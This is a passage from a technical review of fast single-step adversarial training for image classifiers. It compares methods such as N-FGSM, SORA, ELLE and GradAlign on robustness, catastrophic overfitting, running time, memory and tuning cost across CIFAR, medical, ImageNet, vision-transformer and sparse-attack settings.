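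RS-FGSM is stable on PreActResNet-18 but not on ResNet-18, although the two networks differ mainly in where they place the normalization and activation layers. Judging by the averages and standard deviations, RS-FGSM collapsed in none of the three runs on PreActResNet-18, one on SENet-18, two on ResNet-18 and all three on WideResNet-28-10. Tests on PreActResNet-18 alone would have shown no problem at this budget.

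Some of the failures may come from the implementation. Unlike the original, this study's NuAT uses a fixed penalty weight and an ordinary RS-FGSM attack. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached only 18.60%, compared with 50.10% in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Teymourian and colleagues report that ELLE's penalty grew so large on WideResNet-28-10 that the computation overflowed, but ELLE's inventors had trained the same type of network for 200 epochs without such a failure. ATAS also did worse on ResNet-18 than in its inventors' tests, reaching 38.06% instead of 45.38%.

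### PathMNIST

Teymourian and colleagues argue that fast methods have become too closely adapted to a few sets of everyday photographs, so they added two medical datasets. One of these, PathMNIST, contains 28×28 colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, with about 90,000 training images and 7,180 test images. The classes differ in size, so a network that gives every test image the most common label scores 18.64% under any attack.

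The table gives the results for PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 60.34% | 1.72% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 45.71% | 0.78% | 0.77% |
| ZeroGrad | 67.22% | 5.69% | 1.21% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 18.84% | 1.90% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 81.43% | 23.75% | 1.89% |
| NuAT | 82.73% | 25.69% | 10.43% |
| MultiGrad | 82.11% | 37.29% | 24.94% |
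| ELLE | 79.80% | 40.52% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 43.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 training | 83.49% | 47.50% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 training | 77.62% | 54.47% | 50.70% |

Half of the single-step methods in the table have close to zero accuracy under AutoAttack. Testing N-FGSM and AAER with PGD-10 alone would have been misleading, because they appear weak but partly robust under PGD-10 and lose nearly all of their accuracy under AutoAttack.

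SORA is the best single-step method here, but ELLE is less than one point behind, and on SENet-18 ELLE leads by 39.88% to 34.76%. Two-step PGD training beats SORA on all four networks, and ten-step training beats it by 15 points on PreActResNet-18. The gaps between single-step and multi-step training are much smaller on CIFAR-10, so results from that dataset would have understated how much robustness single-step training loses on tissue images.

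These results come from SORA's inventors, who chose two of its settings on PathMNIST itself but ran most of the other methods with settings from their original papers. Some of those methods improve with tuning. Halving N-FGSM's attack step raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. One AAER setting reached 32.58%, but most of the others they tried produced a network that always chose the most common class. The researchers list only PGD-10 accuracy for these tuned versions, so the improvements may be smaller under AutoAttack.

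TissueMNIST, the second medical dataset, is a fairer test because the researchers did no tuning on it. It contains greyscale images of kidney cells in eight classes. With PreActResNet-18 and a smaller perturbation budget of 3/255, N-FGSM reached 48.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.06% for SORA and 48.56% for PGD-10 training. RS-FGSM, ZeroGrad and ATAS fell almost to zero. N-FGSM's default settings, which had failed on the first medical dataset, nearly matched multi-step training on this one.

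The evidence that SORA is more robust than N-FGSM comes mainly from PathMNIST and ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and TissueMNIST, with four networks each, SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack is never more than about 0.2 points higher than N-FGSM's, and it is more than two points lower on Tiny-ImageNet with WideResNet-28-10. SORA's clean accuracy is usually higher, by six points in that last case.

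### ImageNet

ImageNet-100 consists of 100 ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels, with about 117,000 training images. With PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured the following accuracies:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The experiment confirms that plain FGSM training can collapse on large images too. The order of the other three methods is less certain because each result comes from a single run. SORA's lead of one to three points in robust accuracy could change with another seed, though its eight-point lead in clean accuracy is less likely to be due to chance. The comparison has no multi-step training baseline, so it doesn't show how much robustness the three methods lose relative to one.

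On full ImageNet with ResNet-50, Mehouachi and Jabari compared lp-FGSM with results from de Jorge and colleagues. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | lp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.21% | 36.86% | 38.07% | 37.94% |
| 4/255 | 25.86% | 25.12% | 26.28% | 28.35% |
| 6/255 | 0.08% | 16.49% | 17.12% | 19.79% |

At 2/255 the choice of method hardly matters. At 6/255 lp-FGSM leads by almost three points, and its clean accuracy of 48.61% is about one point above N-FGSM's. But Mehouachi and Jabari ran only lp-FGSM themselves, so differences in training could explain part of the lead. They also didn't use AutoAttack, under which lp-FGSM lost most of its advantage on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

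All the figures at 6/255 are below the 20.6% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain FGSM run reached, so differences between runs or set-ups may affect the figures more than the choice of remedy does. A convincing ranking on ImageNet would need several seeds of each method in one codebase, and these results include no such comparison.

### Vision transformers

Most work on catastrophic overfitting uses convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. Earlier work suggested that vision transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting.

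Teymourian and colleagues trained ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, on three datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain FGSM training did not collapse. Accuracy was 25.41% under FGSM, 25.39% under PGD-10 and 21.91% under AutoAttack. RS-FGSM and two-step PGD training both reached 22.21% under AutoAttack, and N-FGSM reached 21.52%, so noise made almost no difference. PertAlign, the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step, stayed close to 1, whereas it can fall to about 0.7 in ResNets. On CIFAR-100, the same methods were within half a point of each other.

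On PathMNIST, however, ViT-Small did collapse, so the architecture alone doesn't prevent it. After plain FGSM training, its accuracy was 82.40% under FGSM, higher than its 56.96% on clean images, but only 8.02% under AutoAttack. RS-FGSM and N-FGSM training did no better under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 25.74% and two-step PGD training reached 43.09%.

The vision transformer may also have stayed stable on CIFAR-10 simply because it had not fit the images closely enough to exploit a weakness in the attack. Vision transformers need a lot of data, and the one trained with FGSM reached only 38.04% clean accuracy, less than half that of the convolutional networks. Teymourian and colleagues describe the experiments as a feasibility test and call for further study. Larger transformers, which are usually pretrained on a much bigger dataset, could behave differently.

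### Sparse attacks

All the results so far concern attackers who may change every pixel a little. A sparse attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, so the budget is the number of pixels changed. A common test on CIFAR-10 allows 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, or about 2%.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that single-step training fails against sparse attacks. They trained with Sparse-PGD, which searches for both the pixels to change and their new values, and tested with Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of strong sparse attacks. On CIFAR-10, training with 20 steps gave 36.2% robust accuracy, while training with one step gave 0.0%.

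This collapse looks different from the usual one, in which a model suddenly switches from robust to fragile within a few updates. Here, clean accuracy fluctuated sharply throughout training. Starting the attack from a random perturbation did not help.

The cause also seems to differ from that of collapse in FGSM training, where a shorter step in the same direction often fools the network. Zhong and colleagues scaled their one-step perturbations to different lengths and found no length that worked well. Accuracy was 77.5% on clean images, 69.1% with perturbations at a fifth of the full length, and 90.4% at full length, while Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. They conclude that the single step perturbs the wrong pixels, so changing its length can't fix the problem. In their tests, GradAlign, ATTA and adaptive step sizes were ineffective or insufficient.

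They trace part of the difficulty to the way the training loss depends on the weights. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the weights, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations for each. Under smoothness assumptions about the network, the gradients of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights differ by at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4C

where A, B and C are constants of the network. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the others need not. A tiny weight update can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient can then jump. Sparse attacks allow larger jumps because the attacker can switch to entirely different pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, two perturbations within the usual budget of 8/255 are at most 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance. Two perturbations of 20 pixels each can be 11 apart.

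Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. Soft labels spread some of the target probability over other classes, which limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. A mixed loss, (1 − α) times the clean loss plus α times the adversarial loss, reduces how far the gradient can jump. TRADES combines both ideas, using the network's prediction on the clean image as the soft label for the attacked one. The researchers also tried soft labels based on the network's past predictions, along with noise from N-FGSM.

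The table gives accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels. Every row uses one attack step.

| Training loss | Alone | With noise | With labels from past predictions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Mixed clean and adversarial loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, cross-entropy attack | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
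| TRADES, attack on its own loss | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Noise alone is often sufficient against ordinary attacks, but it has almost no effect here. Soft labels have the largest effect, and training with the mixed loss still collapses without them. The best one-step version reaches 63.0%, while 20-step TRADES training reaches 61.7% without the additions and 65.5% with them.

The evidence doesn't fully support the title's claim that loss smoothing is required. The theory gives upper limits on how rough the loss can be, and lowering an upper limit doesn't guarantee a smoother loss. The researchers measured much stronger curvature in the weights for sparse training than for training against ordinary attacks, even with a budget of one pixel. But the sparse network in that comparison had collapsed, while the other had been trained with GradAlign, which prevents collapse. The collapse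 may therefore have caused some of the roughness.

An experiment with 20-step training supports their explanation better. The standard version stops each attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Without that rule, even 20-step training collapsed and its weight gradients became very large, so a poor single step can't be the whole cause.

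## Measuring the cost against multi-step training

Single-step training is meant to save computation, so a remedy for catastrophic overfitting is worthwhile only if training with it still takes much less computation than multi-step training. Counting gradient computations gives a first estimate of how much computation a method needs. Actual running times can be quite different, and neither measure includes memory use or the trial runs needed to find good settings.

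### Counting passes

De Jorge and colleagues compare methods by the number of passes per weight update, where one pass sends a batch of images forward through the network and computes gradients on the way back. They ignore the computation needed to add noise, clip, or, in ZeroGrad, sort gradient components, because the passes require far more.

| Method | Passes per update | Purpose | Relative to FGSM |
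|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, RS-FGSM, N-FGSM, ZeroGrad | 2 | attack, weight update | 1.0 |
| NuAT | 3 | attack, clean images, attacked images | 1.5 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | two attack steps, weight update | 1.5 |
| MultiGrad | 4 | three gradients for the attack, weight update | 2.0 |
| ELLE | 5 | attack, weight update, three points for the penalty | 2.5 |
| GradAlign | about 6 | attack, weight update, penalty | 3.0 |
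| PGD-10 | 11 | ten attack steps, weight update | 5.5 |

The counts for NuAT and ELLE follow from their training procedures. NuAT needs only three passes if the program computes the clean images' scores once and uses them for both the attack and the loss. Teymourian and colleagues describe ELLE's penalty as three forward passes, but the weight update must also backpropagate through all three points, so each counts as a full pass. GradAlign's count is converted from a measured slowdown, because double backpropagation has no exact equivalent in ordinary passes.

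De Jorge and colleagues also write that a PGD-10 attack takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM. That is true of the attack alone. Both methods need one more pass to update the weights, which reduces the ratio to 5.5 for a full training step.

### Running times

Pan and Yao timed every method in their benchmark. The table gives seconds per training run, with the ratio to N-FGSM in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
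|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,941 (1.00) | 8,163 (1.00) |
| LIET | 2,605 (1.34) | 11,463 (1.40) |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 (1.36) | 11,200 (1.37) |
| NuAT | 2,937 (1.51) | 15,309 (1.88) |
| ELLE | 2,943 (1.52) | 19,270 (2.36) |
| GradAlign | 5,612 (2.89) | 35,944 (4.40) |
| Multi-step | 6,954 (3.58) | 28,575 (3.50) |

On CIFAR-10, ELLE takes about as long as NuAT despite needing two more passes, probably because a batch of 128 small images doesn't keep a graphics processor (GPU) fully busy. ELLE's three extra points don't depend on one another, so the GPU can use its idle capacity to process them together. PGD can't save time this way because each step starts where the previous one ended. Tiny-ImageNet images have four times as many pixels and leave less idle capacity, and ELLE's ratio there is 2.36, close to the 2.5 expected from the number of passes.

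GradAlign slows down the most on the larger images. On CIFAR-10 it takes 19% less time than multi-step training, but on Tiny-ImageNet it takes 26% longer, about ten hours instead of eight, because computing its penalty takes longer than the attack steps it replaces. It is also less robust than the multi-step reference with averaged weights on both datasets.

NuAT also computes the singular values of a matrix with one column per class, which the pass count doesn't include. GAT uses the same number of passes but doesn't compute singular values. NuAT took 2% longer than GAT on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 6% longer on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

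Multi-step training takes about 3.5 times as long as N-FGSM in the benchmark, while counting passes gives an expected ratio of 4 for seven attack steps and 5.5 for ten. Some work, such as loading and cropping images, takes the same time for every method, so it makes up a larger share of a short run. Where this fixed work is small, pass counts can be very accurate. In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the times per epoch for "free" training, FGSM and PGD-7 were in the ratio 1 : 1.94 : 8.02, close to the pass counts of 1, 2 and 8.

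Small differences in the benchmark's times mean little. On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM took 2,063 seconds alone but 1,731 seconds with the AAER penalty, even though the penalty can only add work. A 20% gap between two methods may therefore reflect the state of the machine rather than the methods.

### Memory

Multi-step training needs no more memory than FGSM, because the program can discard each step's intermediate results before starting the next. In Pan and Yao's Tiny-ImageNet runs, N-FGSM and multi-step training with averaged weights both peaked at 4.56 GB, while several other fast methods needed much more.

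| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1.39 GB | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 1.40 GB | 4.61 GB |
| NuAT | 1.90 GB | 6.58 GB |
| GradAlign | 2.01 GB | 6.76 GB |
| ELLE | 2.50 GB | 8.85 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 2.54 GB | 18.57 GB |

ELLE, NuAT and GradAlign need less extra memory with smaller batches. FGSM-PGI's extra memory depends mainly on the size of the dataset, because it can store a perturbation for every training image. Tiny-ImageNet has 98,000 training images after the validation images are set aside, each with 12,288 values, so storing the perturbations at 4 bytes per value takes 4.8 GB. The momentum version also stores a running total of gradient signs for every image, which doubles this to 9.6 GB. The measured difference from N-FGSM is 14 GB, and temporary copies may account for the rest.

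The same calculation for full ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images at 224×224 pixels, gives roughly 770 GB for a single set of perturbations. A program could keep them outside the GPU, but it would have to move them back and forth for every batch. LIET and FGSM-UAP avoid the problem almost entirely. In the benchmark, LIET was slightly more robust than FGSM-PGI, and FGSM-UAP slightly less.

### The six-minute and twelve-hour runs

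Much of the early interest in fast adversarial training came from two results Wong and colleagues reported in 2020. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in six minutes on one GPU, and an ImageNet network to 43% at 2/255 in twelve hours on four GPUs. Earlier PGD training on CIFAR-10 had taken about 80 hours.

They combined RS-FGSM with techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly. The two main techniques were a cyclic learning rate, which rises to a high maximum and then falls to zero, and mixed-precision arithmetic, which uses numbers with fewer bits for many calculations. Both also speed up PGD training, so the CIFAR-10 timings can be used to separate their contribution from that of RS-FGSM.

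| Training method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |
| "Free", original code | 205 | 197.77 | 674.39 |
| PGD-7, faster techniques | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| "Free", faster techniques | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| RS-FGSM, faster techniques | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

RS-FGSM is 783 times as fast as the original PGD code. Changing the training set-up while keeping PGD-7 accounts for a factor of 284, and replacing PGD-7 with a single step accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. The single step makes each epoch about four times as fast, but RS-FGSM takes 15 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, compared with ten for PGD-7.

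Even the factor of 284 is only partly due to better techniques. Running fewer epochs accounts for a factor of about 20 and faster epochs for another 14 or so, but the original code also used a different, much larger network. The comparison also depends on the target accuracy, since PGD-7 needed 69 minutes to reach its best accuracy of 50.69%.

The ImageNet result compares RS-FGSM only with "free" training, so none of its speedup comes from replacing a multi-step attack. "Free" training took 52.20 hours, or 38.76 with mixed precision, and RS-FGSM took 12.14. Most of the remaining gap comes from the number of passes through the data. RS-FGSM made 30 passes (15 epochs at two passes each), while "free" training made 92. RS-FGSM also started on smaller images before moving to larger ones.

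RS-FGSM trained ImageNet networks faster than "free" training, but the networks were less accurate on clean images. At 2/255, the two methods were equally robust, with clean accuracy of 60.90% for RS-FGSM and 64.37% for "free" training. At 4/255, the gap in clean accuracy grew to five points, and "free" training was also about one point more robust.

### "Free" training at equal time

"Free" adversarial training uses each pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. It is called "free" because the attack needs no separate passes. Each batch is repeated several times (eight on CIFAR-10) to strengthen the perturbation.

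"Free" training uses little compute per pass, but it needs many passes. De Jorge and colleagues ran it for 96 epochs and N-FGSM for 30, which comes to 96 passes through the data against 60, because N-FGSM makes two passes per epoch. "Free" training therefore used 1.6 times as much compute, yet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it reached only 46.03% accuracy under PGD-50-10, two points less than N-FGSM. It also collapsed at larger budgets, completely on CIFAR-10 at 14/255 and on SVHN at 8/255.

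In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the two methods' training times differ by no more than about 4% on any dataset, so their accuracies under AutoAttack are directly comparable.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" training | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |

N-FGSM is three to five points more accurate than "Free" training for the same training time. "Free" training was stable in these runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25 points, so occasional collapses don't explain its lower accuracy.

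### Two-step PGD

Two-step PGD (PGD-2) is harder to beat, because it takes only one more pass than N-FGSM. The next table gives de Jorge and colleagues' PGD-50-10 results for PreActResNet-18. PGD-2 and N-FGSM trained for the same number of epochs, so PGD-2 took about one and a half times as long.

| Data and budget | N-FGSM | PGD-2 training | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.12% | 49.58% | 51.33% |
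| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 36.43% | 38.13% | 39.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 14/255 | 32.11% | 22.89% | 36.02% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 26.46% | 27.38% | 28.55% |
| CIFAR-100, 14/255 | 16.33% | 10.55% | 18.72% |
| SVHN, 6/255 | 58.42% | 60.53% | 63.90% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 45.63% | 20.68% | 53.95% |

Where PGD-2 is stable, it closes roughly half the gap between N-FGSM and PGD-10 training on the CIFAR datasets. Training N-FGSM for 45 epochs instead of 30 would match PGD-2's training time, but it probably wouldn't close the gap, since even a much longer schedule barely improved N-FGSM's best checkpoint.

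At larger budgets, N-FGSM is both faster than PGD-2 and less likely to collapse. The low PGD-2 averages at 14/255 on the CIFAR datasets and at 8/255 on SVHN indicate that some runs collapse, and in those runs the extra step gives no benefit. The budget at which this happens depends on the dataset, as it does for RS-FGSM.

GAT and NuAT are fairer to compare with PGD-2 because they also use three passes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both were slightly more accurate under PGD-50-10 than PGD-2 training, so using the third pass for a consistency penalty worked better than using it for a second attack step. At 12/255, both lost most of their robustness, while PGD-2 remained stable.

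Adding N-FGSM's noise can prevent this failure. At 10/255, de Jorge and colleagues combined N-FGSM with GAT's penalty and reached 44.97%, compared with 43.34% for GAT, 43.30% for PGD-2 and 45.02% for PGD-10 training. The combination nearly matched ten-step training with about a quarter of the passes. However, these accuracies were measured under PGD, and in Pan and Yao's benchmark, switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowered GAT's accuracy by about a point more than it lowered that of multi-step training.

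A second attack step is worth more on harder data such as PathMNIST, where PGD-2 training was clearly more robust than SORA.

### Tuning as a cost

All these times assume that the first run uses good settings. If a multi-step run takes M seconds and a fast run takes F, the fast method saves M − F seconds, which is enough time for M/F − 1 additional fast runs. The benchmark times give the following numbers of extra runs.

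| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| LIET | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| FGSM-PGI | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| NuAT | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| ELLE | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| GradAlign | 0.2 | none |

Training N-FGSM at three noise levels on CIFAR-10 takes 5,823 seconds, still less than one multi-step run, but a fourth level brings the total to 7,764 seconds and eliminates the saving. On Tiny-ImageNet, a single extra run of NuAT or ELLE is enough to eliminate it. Compared with PGD-10 by number of passes, N-FGSM allows 4.5 extra runs before the saving is gone.

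Teymourian and colleagues argue that many fast methods "hide large tuning costs", and their searches over the settings of competing methods support this. They tried five penalty weights for GradAlign on PathMNIST, which took as much computation as 15 FGSM runs or 2.7 PGD-10 runs, and none worked. A shorter N-FGSM step helped on PathMNIST but hurt on CIFAR-10, so the search may have to be repeated for each dataset.

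SORA, their own method, also needs tuning. They tested three values for each of its three settings, 27 combinations in all, on each of three datasets. By pass count, the 27 runs on one dataset take about as much computation as five PGD-10 training runs. The choice of settings matters most on PathMNIST, where accuracy under PGD-10 attack ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% and eight of the 27 results were below 40%. Even the best result was well below what PGD-10 training reached.

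Adopting SORA's published settings avoids this search, and multi-step training also has settings to choose, such as the learning rate. A search is also worthwhile if many networks can use the same settings. After 27 trial runs of a two-pass method, the total compute falls below that of PGD-10 training once the chosen settings have been used to train seven networks. For a single network on unfamiliar data, ten-step training can easily take less compute.

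Shorter trial runs would reduce the compute needed for a search, but they can miss a collapse late in training. Testing every candidate thoroughly also takes a lot of compute. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images withstand the first attack in AutoAttack, the two targeted attacks need about 9 million single-image passes, and Square Attack needs up to 25 million forward passes. Training N-FGSM for 100 epochs takes about 10 million passes, so a full test takes at least as much compute as the training. It takes less compute to compare settings with PGD on validation images, run AutoAttack on a few hundred of those images for the best candidates, and save the full test for the final network.
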